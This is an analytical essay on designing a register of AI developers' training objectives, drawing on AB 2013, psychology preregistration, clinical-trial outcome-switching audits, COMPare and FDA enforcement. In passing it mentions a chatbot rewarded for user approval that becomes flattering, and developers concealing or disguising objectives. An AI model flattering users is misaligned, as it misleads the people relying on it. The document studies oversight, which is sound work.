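A law has a *specification gap* when the disclosures it requires cannot serve its stated aim. Supporters of AB 2013 wanted to help Californians make informed choices about AI products. After critics raised concerns about trade secrets and unclear definitions, legislators weakened the requirement from "a description" of the training data to "a high-level summary" and accepted general ranges for the amount of data. Google then published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the disclosures they compared is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, including Anthropic's, which gave the most detail.

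This gap should be easier to close for objectives, because a register would have a narrower aim. To notice a switch, readers mainly need the fields in Tern's entry and the standing instructions, which developers already have. A register would also cover how developers weight training examples. Shen's team note that developers can design an algorithm to make some examples count for more than others, and that no current transparency requirement covers this. But lobbying could weaken the register in the same way, until an entry that said only "we optimise for helpfulness" was enough to comply.

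An *enforcement gap* means that nobody makes sure companies disclose, or disclose truthfully. Shen and colleagues cite American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the consumer law that probably applies allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer may reasonably risk that penalty rather than make an honest disclosure that invites a copyright lawsuit.

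The enforcement gap applies fully to objectives. An entry showing that a company had chosen a model for its user return rate would be useful evidence for anyone who later sued over the model's flattery, so the company would have a reason to leave it out. The omission would also be harder for outsiders to detect than a missing dataset, because the finished model contains no record of why the developer chose it. Readers of medical registries can at least compare an entry with a published article, even though enforcement is weak.

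An *impact gap* occurs when accurate disclosures change nobody's behaviour. Readers may not understand them, or may have no better product to choose. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. When food producers had to declare sesame, more of them listed it as an ingredient, because they risked less by declaring too much than too little. A chatbot developer could likewise list every launch metric it might use, from accuracy to subscriptions, so that no later choice would contradict the entry. To prevent this, a register would have to require developers to name the metric that decided each release.

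Confused readers are less of a problem when companies disclose objectives. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else, and a table of reward weights suits these readers. The lack of alternatives is a more serious problem. If every leading company rewards its chatbot for users' approval, a person who dislikes this has no better chatbot to switch to, however clearly the companies disclose it.

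### The critics of preregistration in psychology

Psychologists began registering their plans because they have a lot of freedom in how they analyse data. Maziarz cites a simulation that varied five common choices, such as whether to add more observations or drop one of the conditions. Together, these choices raised the chance of a false positive from 5 per cent to more than 60 per cent.

Aba Szollosi and six co-authors nevertheless rejected the remedy in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, originally titled "Preregistration is redundant, at best". They argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it, and that recording the test in advance does not strengthen a weak link. They also see little reason to expect registering a study to lead researchers to better theories.

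In a later blog post, *Unpacking the Disagreement*, two of the team, Donkin and Szollosi, restate the case, writing that preregistration is "not diagnostic of good science". An explanation proposed after the results can be as good as one proposed before them, provided its other implications fit what scientists have already observed. Researchers should disclose what they observed, but in this view it does not matter when. Registration also comes too late to remove a researcher's preferences, which have already influenced the choice of question and the design of the study.

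In *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, Brian Nosek and colleagues argue that preregistration separates planned from unplanned research by reducing flexibility that would otherwise go unnoticed, though they admit that it takes practice. BETA, the Australian government's behavioural economics team, agrees with the critics that registration cannot make up for a weak theory. But it asks how strong a theory would have to be to settle every choice about outcomes, outliers and missing data. Without a plan, even a well-intentioned researcher might report only the analysis that confirms the theory.

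The evidence that preregistration improves results is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have a lower proportion of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors, but they more often included a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs. Maziarz concludes from the wider literature that registration reduces selective publication and makes it harder to adjust an analysis until it succeeds, but that the size of the benefit depends on how strict the plan is.

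Most of this critique does not apply to AI objectives. Szollosi's team ask whether a scientific claim is sound, which readers can judge from the data and the argument. A register of objectives would show whether a developer had kept to its earlier statement, which cannot be judged without knowing the order of events. BETA similarly suggests that the case for registration may be stronger for evaluating whether a government programme meets its objectives than for testing a theory.

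Two of the critics' warnings do apply. The first is that a registered objective may still be a bad one. A company could register time spent on its site as its only aim and pursue it faithfully, while customers mistook the registration for approval. The second is "pre-hacking", Maziarz's term for choosing a study design likely to give a publishable result and then registering it. An AI developer might discover in private tests that rewarding "warmth" brings users back as reliably as rewarding return visits. It could then register warmth as the objective, and no later version would have to depart from the entry.

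### If only a regulator could read the entries

The objections about rivals and attackers apply mainly to a public register, as does the worry about confusing consumers, who would never see a confidential one. Companies would also have less reason to write vaguely in a confidential register, because competitors could not read the details.

The other objections apply to any register, even a confidential one. A startup would need the same legal advice for a confidential entry if mistakes carried the same penalties. A regulator would have to sort through the same hundreds of adjustments, with no outside researchers to help. Companies could still hide an objective in a catch-all list or register a respectable substitute such as warmth. Perault notes that the Ninth Circuit has held that the First Amendment also limits requirements to disclose information only to the government.

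Confidentiality would make enforcement harder, since journalists, rivals and most employees could not notice false entries. A confidential register also could not be justified by the argument that people deserve to know what developers train AI systems to pursue. A mixed register would reduce both problems. Developers could publish the names of their reward signals, the launch metric and the direction of each change, and disclose the exact weights only to an auditor. Tern's users could then have read in May that approval counted for more than before, but not how much more.

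## How often trial registries reveal switched outcomes

A registry of AI objectives would be of little use if developers could depart from their entries undetected. In medicine, researchers have compared thousands of trial registrations with the articles that followed. In about a third of trials, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. A registry makes such switches visible only if the investigators filed a clear entry in time and someone compares it with the article.

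### How registration became compulsory

The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but few investigators used registries until journals required them to. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, date the change to 2005, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration before the first patient enrols a condition of publication in its member journals. In 2007 a US law expanded the duty to register and authorised fines for unregistered trials.

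Registries approved by the World Health Organization must keep a history of changes to each entry. An investigator can replace the primary outcome on ClinicalTrials.gov at any time, but the old version stays in the public archive.

### What the audits found

A 2009 audit by Mathieu and co-authors covered cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology trials published in prominent journals in 2008. Of the 147 trials with an adequate registry entry, 46 (31 per cent) had a different primary outcome in the article. Among these, Jones and colleagues report that 22 articles introduced a new primary outcome and 15 left out the registered one. Smaller numbers exchanged a primary outcome for a secondary one (an outcome that investigators measure but do not mainly judge the trial by), or reported the same outcome at a different time.

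*Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mathieu's team could assess the effect of 23 switches, 19 of which favoured a statistically significant result. Jones and colleagues later found eight audits that had examined this, and in the median audit only half of the switches favoured significance. They think the true share is probably higher, because auditors often could not tell what effect a switch had.

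Their review covered 27 audits, with a median of 65 trials per audit. The median rate of switched primary outcomes was 31 per cent, the same rate Mathieu found. Rates in individual audits ranged from 0 per cent (none of 66 trials) to 100 per cent, in an audit that could compare only one trial.

Most of those audits covered a single medical specialty or a few journals. For *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues drew a random sample of trial articles published between 2011 and 2015 across all fields of medicine. Two reviewers independently compared each article with the original registry entry and almost always agreed. Of the 389 trials, 130 (33 per cent) had changed a primary outcome. In 66 of these, the registered primary outcome was missing from the article or no longer labelled "primary", and in 40 the article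 introduced a new primary outcome.

Chen and colleagues also measured whether trials that switched outcomes had more impressive results. They compared odds ratios, which are the odds of a bad result with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower ratio means a larger benefit. The ratios were on average 16 per cent lower in trials that had switched, equivalent to about 0.67 instead of 0.80. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the difference shrank to 4 per cent, which could easily be chance, when the team left out trials that compared more than two groups of patients.

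Among large recent audits, the highest rate of outcome switching comes from COVID-19 trials. In *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022) examined every English-language report they could find, up to May 2021, of randomised trials of COVID-19 drug treatments. They could compare the registered and reported primary outcomes of 212 trials, and 104 (49 per cent) had switched. In one trial, the registered outcome was the change in patients' condition at day 7, but the investigators reported the change at day 15.

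Some of these changes were probably sensible, since doctors were learning about a new disease while the trials ran. But only 16 of the 104 reports justified the switch, even though Kapp and colleagues counted any report that pointed out which outcome had changed. Peer review did little to help. Of the 78 trials that were posted as preprints before peer review and later published in journals, only one added a justification.

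Failure to disclose changes is the most consistent finding. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), the largest synthesis so far, combines 89 audits. It estimates that, on average, 29 to 37 per cent of studies changed a primary outcome and 50 to 75 per cent changed a secondary outcome. Only 4 to 19 per cent of the studies with a changed outcome disclosed a change.

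### Why the rates differ

The rates vary partly because auditors read different versions of the registry entry. Jones and colleagues found a median rate of 26 per cent in audits that compared articles with the entry as it stood on the day of the search. The median was 41 per cent in audits that included only trials registered before they began and used the outcome on record at that point. The second rate is probably higher because some investigators later edit their entries to match what they publish. In the hypothetical heart trial, the investigators could change the registered outcome from deaths at one year to breathlessness at three months, and a reader who checked only the current entry would see no discrepancy with the article.

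Auditors also disagree about what counts as a switch. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints*, found switches in 39 of 216 cancer drug trials, or 18 per cent. They classed 19 of these as minor, for example because the investigators had reworded the outcome or picked one from a registered list. Without the minor switches, the rate would be 9 per cent.

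The rate also depends on which trials are counted. Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022), in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, report switches in 23 of 101 trials, none of which mentioned the change in the article. They could not assess 15 of the 101, because the article named no clear primary outcome or the registry entry was too imprecise. Excluding those 15 raises the rate from 23 to 27 per cent.

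None of the six audit characteristics tested in the 2023 synthesis, including the medical discipline and the version of the registry entry, clearly explained the spread in rates. The synthesis estimates that a new audit could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 10 to 68 per cent. With so much unexplained variation within medicine, nobody can use these figures to predict how often AI developers would depart from their registry entries.

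A mismatch also does not prove that anyone chose an outcome for its results. Prieto and colleagues describe a review of 600 trials taken from Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on medical treatments. The reviewers found a registry record or a protocol (the detailed plan for a trial) for only 123 of them. They judged that 110 of these had no risk of biased reporting of the primary outcome and that six had a high risk. Serious cases may therefore be a small minority among trials with these documents, but the reviewers could not check most of the 600.

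### How COMPare checked 67 trials

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes the most thorough of these checks, which covered six weeks of trials from late 2015. All five journals that published the trials endorse CONSORT, a set of reporting standards that requires investigators to report every prespecified outcome and to declare and explain any change made after the trial began.

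For each trial, the team worked through the same steps:

1. One researcher collected the article, its appendices, the registry entry and any protocol.
2. The researcher looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, or a later one whose change log showed the original outcomes. If there was none, the researcher used the last version of the registry entry from before the start, going back through the registry's archive where necessary.
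3. The researcher listed every prespecified outcome, then read the article and appendices in full to see whether each one appeared, and whether it had moved between primary and secondary.
4. The researcher also listed outcomes that appeared in the article but not in the plan, and noted whether the article declared them as new.
5. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior academic then repeated it with them in a meeting.

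The team counted an openly declared change as correct reporting, without judging the reasons given. It published its coding sheets so that investigators and editors could dispute any entry. It knows of two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it recorded. In both, the article contained the outcome recorded as missing but worded it very differently from the plan.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes | Trials with a discrepancy |
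|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 32 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 26 of 36 (72%) | 25 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 (82%) | 78 of 111 (70%) | 53 | 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 (71%) | 141 of 218 (65%) | 192 | 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 (96%) | 190 of 404 (47%) | 63 | 20 |
| All five | 67 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 450 of 818 (55%) | 365 | 58 |

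Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87 per cent) had at least one discrepancy. Other audits found discrepancies in a third of trials, but this figure is much higher because it includes secondary and added outcomes. Only 13 trials failed to report a prespecified primary outcome. Undeclared new outcomes were the most widespread problem, averaging 5.4 per trial. Investigators declared just 14 per cent of the outcomes they added.

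The differences between journals deserve less weight than the totals. The *BMJ*'s 25 per cent, for instance, rests on four outcomes in three trials. But the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s figures show that a journal can report primary outcomes almost perfectly while failing to report more than half of the secondary ones correctly. An AI register could have the same weakness if readers checked only the main objective and not the smaller reward signals.

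Goldacre and colleagues followed the rule that COMPare applied to trials. They added two measures to their study after writing the protocol, and in the article they identify both and explain why they added them. Declaring such a change takes two or three sentences.

Finding undeclared changes took far longer, between one and seven hours for each of the 67 trials. Much of that time was spent reading long articles for outcomes that might appear in a table, an appendix or a passing remark. If a register of AI objectives used the same fields for every update, like the one for the invented chatbot Tern, its entries would be quicker to compare with each other. But checking them against a developer's specification, release notes and advertisements would be slow in much the same way.

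### The trials that nobody can check

An audit's rate of switching applies only to the trials it could compare. Chen and colleagues excluded 170 of the 559 published trials they began with, or 30 per cent. Four had no registration, 92 were registered only after the study was complete, and 74 had an entry with a missing or unclear primary outcome. Of the full 559, the registry revealed a switch in 23 per cent and agreement in 46 per cent, and the rest could not be compared. The true rate across all 559 could be anywhere from 23 per cent, if none of the excluded trials had switched, to 54 per cent, if all of them had.

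Even this probably understates the gap. Chen's team searched for articles using terms related to registries, so it probably found few unregistered trials. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, who did not search that way, excluded 74 of 290 cancer trials (26 per cent) because the article mentioned no registration. In the audits that Jones and colleagues reviewed, the median share of unregistered trials was 38 per cent, though many of those trials began before the 2005 rule.

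Late registration is common even where journals forbid it. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* examined 181 trials in five psychiatry journals that require registration in advance. Investigators registered 61 of the trials late, half of those by a year or more, and did not register 21 at all. In 39, the outcome was unclear in the article or the registry, or the protocol was in a registry that was not freely available. If these groups do not overlap, only 60 trials could be properly checked for switched outcomes.

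A late entry can be worse than none, because it looks like a prediction. Investigators who already know that a drug relieved breathlessness can register breathlessness as their outcome, and the published article will match the entry. An AI developer could do the same by filing its entry after the A/B test and naming whichever metric favoured its preferred candidate. To prevent this, a registry would have to require the launch metric before the test began. A rule requiring an entry "before release" would still allow it. The evidence that late registrants also switch outcomes more often is weak. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found switches in 24 per cent of late-registered trials and 14 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

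Vague entries can also prevent comparison. Prieto and colleagues cite a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23 (a very large benefit) to 0.94 (almost none), depending on the definition. Investigators who had registered only "bleeding" could have reported any of the eight without contradicting their entry.

Registry entries are often too loose to check against the published article. *Transparency of Outcome Reporting and Trial Registration of Randomized Controlled Trials Published in the Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology* examined 70 trials. Investigators had registered 39 of them, but only two had entries adequate for comparison, and only one of those two matched its article.

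Later edits to an entry are a smaller problem in principle, because the archive preserves the earlier versions, but they are very frequent. In *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues compared the entry at the start of each trial with the final one for 27,227 trials of drugs regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. In 11,078 trials (41 per cent), the investigators had added, removed or substantially modified a primary outcome after the trial began. The rate has fallen over time.

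Such edits were more common in industry-funded trials (48 per cent) than in other trials (33 per cent). This seems to conflict with the cancer audit, in which industry-funded trials were less likely to publish a switched outcome, possibly because companies update their entries more carefully, which would produce more edits but fewer mismatches with the article. If AI companies behaved similarly, a register that kept only the current entry would make them look more consistent than they were.

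### Letting language models do the comparison

Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) point out in *RegCheck* that most registrations go unread because checking them is laborious. Their tool uses language models to compare a registration with the resulting paper. The user first chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the outcomes. Jamie Cummins explains in uniAKTUELL's *Transparency in clinical trials* that the developers leave this choice to the user because they do not want the AI to decide what is relevant.

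*An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration and to identify outcome changes* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best accuracy figures. For each of 150 trials, the researchers gave three OpenAI models the last registry entry from before the trial began and the latest entry, which included results. The models broke each outcome down into parts, such as the measuring instrument and any cutoff, then matched outcomes across the two versions and compared the parts. The researchers compared the models' combined answers with human raters' judgements.

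The system matched 99 per cent of outcomes correctly. It found 195 of the 203 outcomes that had disappeared, 422 of the 431 that investigators had added, and every outcome that had moved between primary and secondary. Processing a trial cost between $0.13 and $1.80, depending on the model. One of the models took 96 seconds per trial, whereas people needed about 27 minutes to check its answers.

The system was less reliable at recognising unchanged outcomes than changed ones. It detected 97 per cent of changed definitions, and 95 per cent of its alarms were correct. But 689 of the 821 outcomes had changed, so there were few that it could wrongly flag. Going by these figures, it wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the 132 unchanged outcomes. Among trials that mostly kept to their plans, false alarms at that rate would take up much of a checker's time. The raters also saw one model's answers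 while making their own judgements, which may have made agreement look better than it was.

Many of the changes that Ying and colleagues' system found were harmless, because investigators had only added a missing detail. By their strict standard, 87 per cent of the outcomes registered in advance were incompletely defined, compared with 26 per cent in the latest entries. They suggest running the system before a trial begins, so that investigators can fix a vague entry while the correction can still constrain them. An AI register could use a similar check to reject an entry that listed only "helpfulness" as an objective.

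Other tests have given more modest results. Bulovic and colleagues checked the model they used, GPT-4o, against 100 records that people had labelled. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.88 for added outcomes and 0.81 for removed ones, but only 0.67 for modified ones. Modifications were by far the most common change in their 27,227 trials, so the overall figure of 41 per cent is fairly uncertain.

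Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested whether small models that anyone can run on a single graphics card could tell if a registered and a reported outcome matched. The task can require medical knowledge. For example, "glycaemic control" is an acceptable match for a particular blood sugar measurement, but "systolic" blood pressure does not match "blood pressure", because it covers only part of it. The majority vote of three models was right for about 90 per cent of 2,496 pairs, with an F1 score of 0.78. Answering "different" every time would have been right for 79 per cent. Older models trained specifically for this task had done better, with F1 scores of up to 0.90 on a somewhat easier version of the data. About one in ten of the small models' explanations for their decisions contained made-up information.

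All three of these studies used models from early 2025 or before, so current ones would probably do better, but some errors come from the documents being judged. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested how well models judged 150 published trials against the reporting standards. A typical mistake was to mark an item "not applicable" when the right answer was "not reported", especially for changes to methods or outcomes. A careful human could make the same mistake, because an article that mentions no change looks the same whether the investigators changed nothing or concealed a change. Only the earlier registry entry can show which they did.

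Ying's and Bulovic's systems compare one registry entry with another, not with a journal article, where the outcomes may be scattered over many pages. Ying and colleagues stress that their system cannot judge whether a change was justified. For AI objectives, comparing successive entries would be the easy part, since detecting a change from 80 to 50 per cent doesn't require a language model. A language model could be useful for searching a developer's announcements for statements that conflict with the registry.

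That search would work only if the developer had written down the new objective. Trial investigators can hardly avoid doing so, because they have to name an outcome to publish a result, but AI developers can release a model without naming the reward signals or the launch metric.

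## What happens after a breach is exposed

Exposing a breach is useful if those responsible then correct the record, or if others behave better because they expect to be caught. In medicine, journals are mainly responsible for correcting articles that report different outcomes from the registered ones. A regulator is responsible for enforcement when investigators finish a trial and never post its results in the registry.

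In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has enforcement power only over what goes into the trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. The FDA can act against a *sponsor*, the company or institution responsible for a trial, that fails to register the trial, withholds required information or submits false information. It cannot use this power against a sponsor that posts complete results and then publishes an article with a different primary outcome.

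### Fifty-eight letters to five journals

COMPare, which found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials it audited, also tested how journals respond when told about them. For each of the 58 trials, the team sent a short letter based on a standard template to the journal before the journal's deadline for correspondence. The letters described the mismatch between planned and reported outcomes without speculating about motives or harm to patients. Goldacre and colleagues then followed the journals' responses until a year after the last letter.

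| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published | Delay | Formal corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5, as online comments (two also in print) | None online | One, to a statement about data sharing |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2, as online comments | None | One, to a trial report |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 | – | None |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 | 150 days on average | None |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 | – | None |
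| All five | 58 | 23 (40%) | 99 days (median) | Two |

The median delay of 99 days combines two different practices. *Annals* and the *BMJ* posted the letters online at once, while *The Lancet*, which had no way to post quick online comments, took 40 to 257 days. *The Lancet* gives readers two weeks to write in about an article, but it published some of COMPare's letters more than six months after the trial appeared.

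Even a published letter leaves the original article unchanged. Only one of the 58 trial reports received a formal correction after COMPare questioned its outcomes. The *BMJ* issued that correction but did not correct another report with similar problems.

A 99-day delay would be a bigger problem for an AI system than for a drug trial. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about once every ten weeks in its first year, so a correction that took 99 days would typically have described a version the company had already replaced.

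These five journals are among the most prestigious in medicine, and other journals might respond differently. The letters were also openly part of a campaign. Goldacre and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected how editors responded, but they cannot tell in which direction.

### What the editors and investigators replied

One of COMPare's first letters to the *New England Journal of Medicine* concerned a trial of nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, for preventing skin cancer. The article omitted six of the ten planned secondary outcomes. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues later published the journal's replies in full. Dan Longo, a deputy editor, wrote that space for letters was very limited and that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", the reporting standards the journal is listed as endorsing. The journal relied on its reviewers and editors to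 judge what each article should include.

When COMPare wrote again, Longo added that articles did not have room for every secondary outcome and that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and the protocol. COMPare answered that journals regularly made room for unplanned outcomes and that the comparison would take readers hours. Three editors answered later letters with four identically worded replies, saying they had found no "clinically meaningful discrepancies" serious enough to correct.

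The journal's position is more reasonable than those form letters suggest. Pre-trial protocols were publicly available for 19 of its 22 trials, a far higher share than at any of the other four journals, and its papers reported nearly all primary outcomes correctly. A missing secondary outcome often makes no difference to what a doctor prescribes. COMPare accepts that many switches leave a trial's main finding intact, but argues that tolerating them makes it easier for investigators to hide switches that are meant to mislead.

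*JAMA* told COMPare halfway through the project that it would publish none of the letters, because they were repetitive and too vague about which outcomes were wrong. The journal would not ordinarily consider letters that only noted a discrepancy with a registration, and it considered errors in registry entries more a matter for those who oversee the registries. COMPare removed the repetition and listed every misreported outcome in its remaining letters to *JAMA*, but the journal neither published them nor replied.

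*Annals* made the fullest case against relying on registries. Its editors wrote that early entries are often outdated, vague or wrong, so they rely primarily on the protocol, which is more detailed. They also argued that investigators can plan badly, so sticking to the plan is not always good science.

Vague entries are common, and COMPare found one *Annals* trial with three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period. But COMPare concludes that investigators who file three different plans have not properly prespecified their outcomes and should say so in their article. The possibility of bad planning also doesn't justify leaving a change undeclared, since CONSORT permits declared changes.

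COMPare could not rely on protocols for the five *Annals* trials because no pre-trial protocol was public for any of them. One article stated that the protocol was available on request, but when COMPare asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* then corrected the statement. In April 2016 it began requiring investigators to submit protocols for publication with their trials, a change it said it had planned before COMPare complained.

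COMPare was a party to these disputes, so its verdict that the editors were wrong calls for some caution, but others can check particular claims against its coding sheets. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, for instance, gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of a hepatitis C trial. For one, the editors cited virus levels in the fourth week of treatment, but the planned outcome was patients' response four weeks after treatment ended.

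Investigators responded too, mostly in *The Lancet*. Goldacre and colleagues' companion analysis of these replies reports that some investigators thought it acceptable to specify outcomes after a trial had started, or argued that certain outcomes were of a kind they need not report. Others asked readers to trust investigators instead of holding them to guidelines, disparaged trial registers, or attacked COMPare's members personally. At *Annals*, the editors responded to four of the five letters by posting a comment that cautioned readers against COMPare's assessments. No investigator there replied about outcome reporting afterwards, although the editors later said they had not meant to discourage replies.

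The COMPare team had hoped to keep checking new trials after the first six weeks, but gave up because the workload was heavy and the journals rejected most of its letters. Investigators who published later therefore had no reason to expect a letter. The team planned to reassess the same five journals to see whether their reporting had improved.

### Missing results and the threat of fines

Sponsors of most later-stage US trials of drugs and medical devices must post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the data for the primary outcome. If they don't, the FDA can act in three steps:

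1. It sends a *preliminary notice*, which asks the sponsor to put the problem right voluntarily. The FDA usually starts a further review 30 days after the sponsor receives it.
2. If the FDA concludes that the sponsor has broken the law, it issues a formal *notice of noncompliance*, which it publishes.
3. It can then seek a fine. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026) explains that the limit is $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 a day if the sponsor still hasn't complied 30 days after the formal notice.

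The FDA has hardly ever gone beyond the first step. As of 24 April 2026, it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, and had never imposed a fine, according to Wicks and Clissold (2026) in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of formal notices still had eight entries, and its penalties column was empty.

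The list also shows that the agency is patient. In the six cases with both dates, the FDA sent its follow-up letter three and a half to ten months after the formal notice. Some sponsors may have posted their results well before that letter, so the dates do not prove that the FDA chose not to impose a daily fine when it could have.

A large share of clinical trial results is missing. On 30 March 2026, the FDA (2026) sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. In an internal analysis, it found no results for 29.6 per cent of the trials that were past their deadline and highly likely to fall under the reporting law. The FDA's press release does not give the number of trials behind that percentage or the period they cover. For some of the 3,000 trials, sponsors may have submitted results that had not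 yet passed the registry's quality checks.

A spokesperson described the March messages as "targeted outreach designed to promote voluntary compliance" and said that notices and fines might follow (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). The messages themselves were not notices of any kind. On 25 November, Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the FDA had sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma in October. "Noncompliance letters" could mean either preliminary or formal notices. No fine has come to light since the March messages.

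Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner in 2026, blamed companies that suppress unfavourable results, and mentioned their concern for their share price. Wicks and Clissold, two lawyers who advise on FDA rules, think this explains only a limited number of cases. In their experience, sponsors usually miss the deadline because staff have left, nobody was clearly responsible for filing, or the company no longer exists. Lawyers in this field have an interest in a charitable explanation, but this one has independent support. *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, which Tidmarsh wrote as head of the FDA's drug centre, cites research showing that large companies generally report better than academic medical centres, which have no share price to protect. Large companies usually have a department for such filings.

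### Why the FDA refused to impose penalties

In February 2023, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a nonprofit that campaigns for access to medicines and research, petitioned the FDA to enforce the law more strictly. It asked for at least 250 preliminary notices a year until compliance improved, fines for sponsors that ignored a formal notice, and a public list of preliminary notices.

A year later, the FDA (2024) refused to commit to a specific number of notices or to impose fines. It argued that the law generally lets an agency decide whether to take enforcement action. It also said that to fine a sponsor, it must gather evidence, choose witnesses and prove the violation at a hearing before an administrative judge. The sponsor can then appeal to a departmental board and after that to a federal court. Staff who prepare such a case are unavailable for other work, such as reviewing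 trial inspections, which the agency may consider more important for public health.

Identifying violations also takes more work than it seems. Most trials on ClinicalTrials.gov are not legally required to post results, and the FDA says no software can reliably pick out those that are. Its staff have to check by hand, partly using confidential documents.

The FDA also maintained that gentler methods work. In December 2023 its commissioner, Califf, reported in *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight* that more than 90 per cent of the 100-plus preliminary notices sent by then had led sponsors to resolve the problem, and that all five formal notices had succeeded without further action.

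That is a much better record than COMPare's letters achieved, but it doesn't show that a threat is enough for sponsors in general. The FDA chose whom to notify, and some of those sponsors would have posted their results eventually anyway. UAEM's *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States* cites a study in which the median trial reported just under a year after its deadline. The larger problem is that the FDA sends so few notices. In 13 years, it sent fewer than one for every twelve trials covered by its messages of March 2026, so even a sponsor that would comply after a notice probably won't receive one if it misses its deadline.

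UAEM estimates that the government could have collected $46 billion in fines. The daily fines apply only after a formal notice, and the FDA has sent few of these, so the figure is better read as a sign of how many results are late than as money owed.

The FDA needs the registry less than anyone else does, which may help explain its priorities. In its reply, it pointed out that companies applying to sell a product give it far more data than they post on ClinicalTrials.gov. Doctors and outside researchers do not see all of that data. Similarly, a regulator or embedded assessor who could read an AI developer's reward settings might see little urgency in correcting the public entry.

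The FDA did grant one of UAEM's requests. On 4 December 2023, it published all its earlier preliminary notices and promised to add new ones every quarter. It expected publicity to encourage more sponsors to comply voluntarily.

### Better behaviour without fines

The best-known evidence that registration changes behaviour by itself comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, showed a significant benefit on their primary outcome (57 per cent), compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8 per cent).

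One explanation is that investigators in the earlier trials could choose a favourable primary outcome after seeing the results, and that registration stopped this. Kaplan and Irvin also found that twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome, which fits that explanation. If those twelve do not include the two successful trials, investigators free to choose could have presented 14 of the 25 as successes, or 56 per cent, almost exactly the earlier rate.

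The study cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Routine treatment for heart disease had improved, which left less room for a new drug to benefit patients, and researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest effects. Journals had also begun to adopt CONSORT, first published in 1996. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations, because the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed and industry co-funding made no difference to the results.

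The timing also weakens the case for registration. Large heart trials run for years, so many of those published soon after 2000 must have started before the registry opened. Their investigators could have registered an outcome before publication, but not before enrolling patients. Audits of later trials found that about a third switched a primary outcome, so registration did not stop the practice in medicine as a whole. Kaplan and Irvin's results are suggestive, but they come from a small group of expensive trials that all had the same public funder.

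If registration did cause the change, it began without any threat of fines, which Congress did not authorise until 2007.

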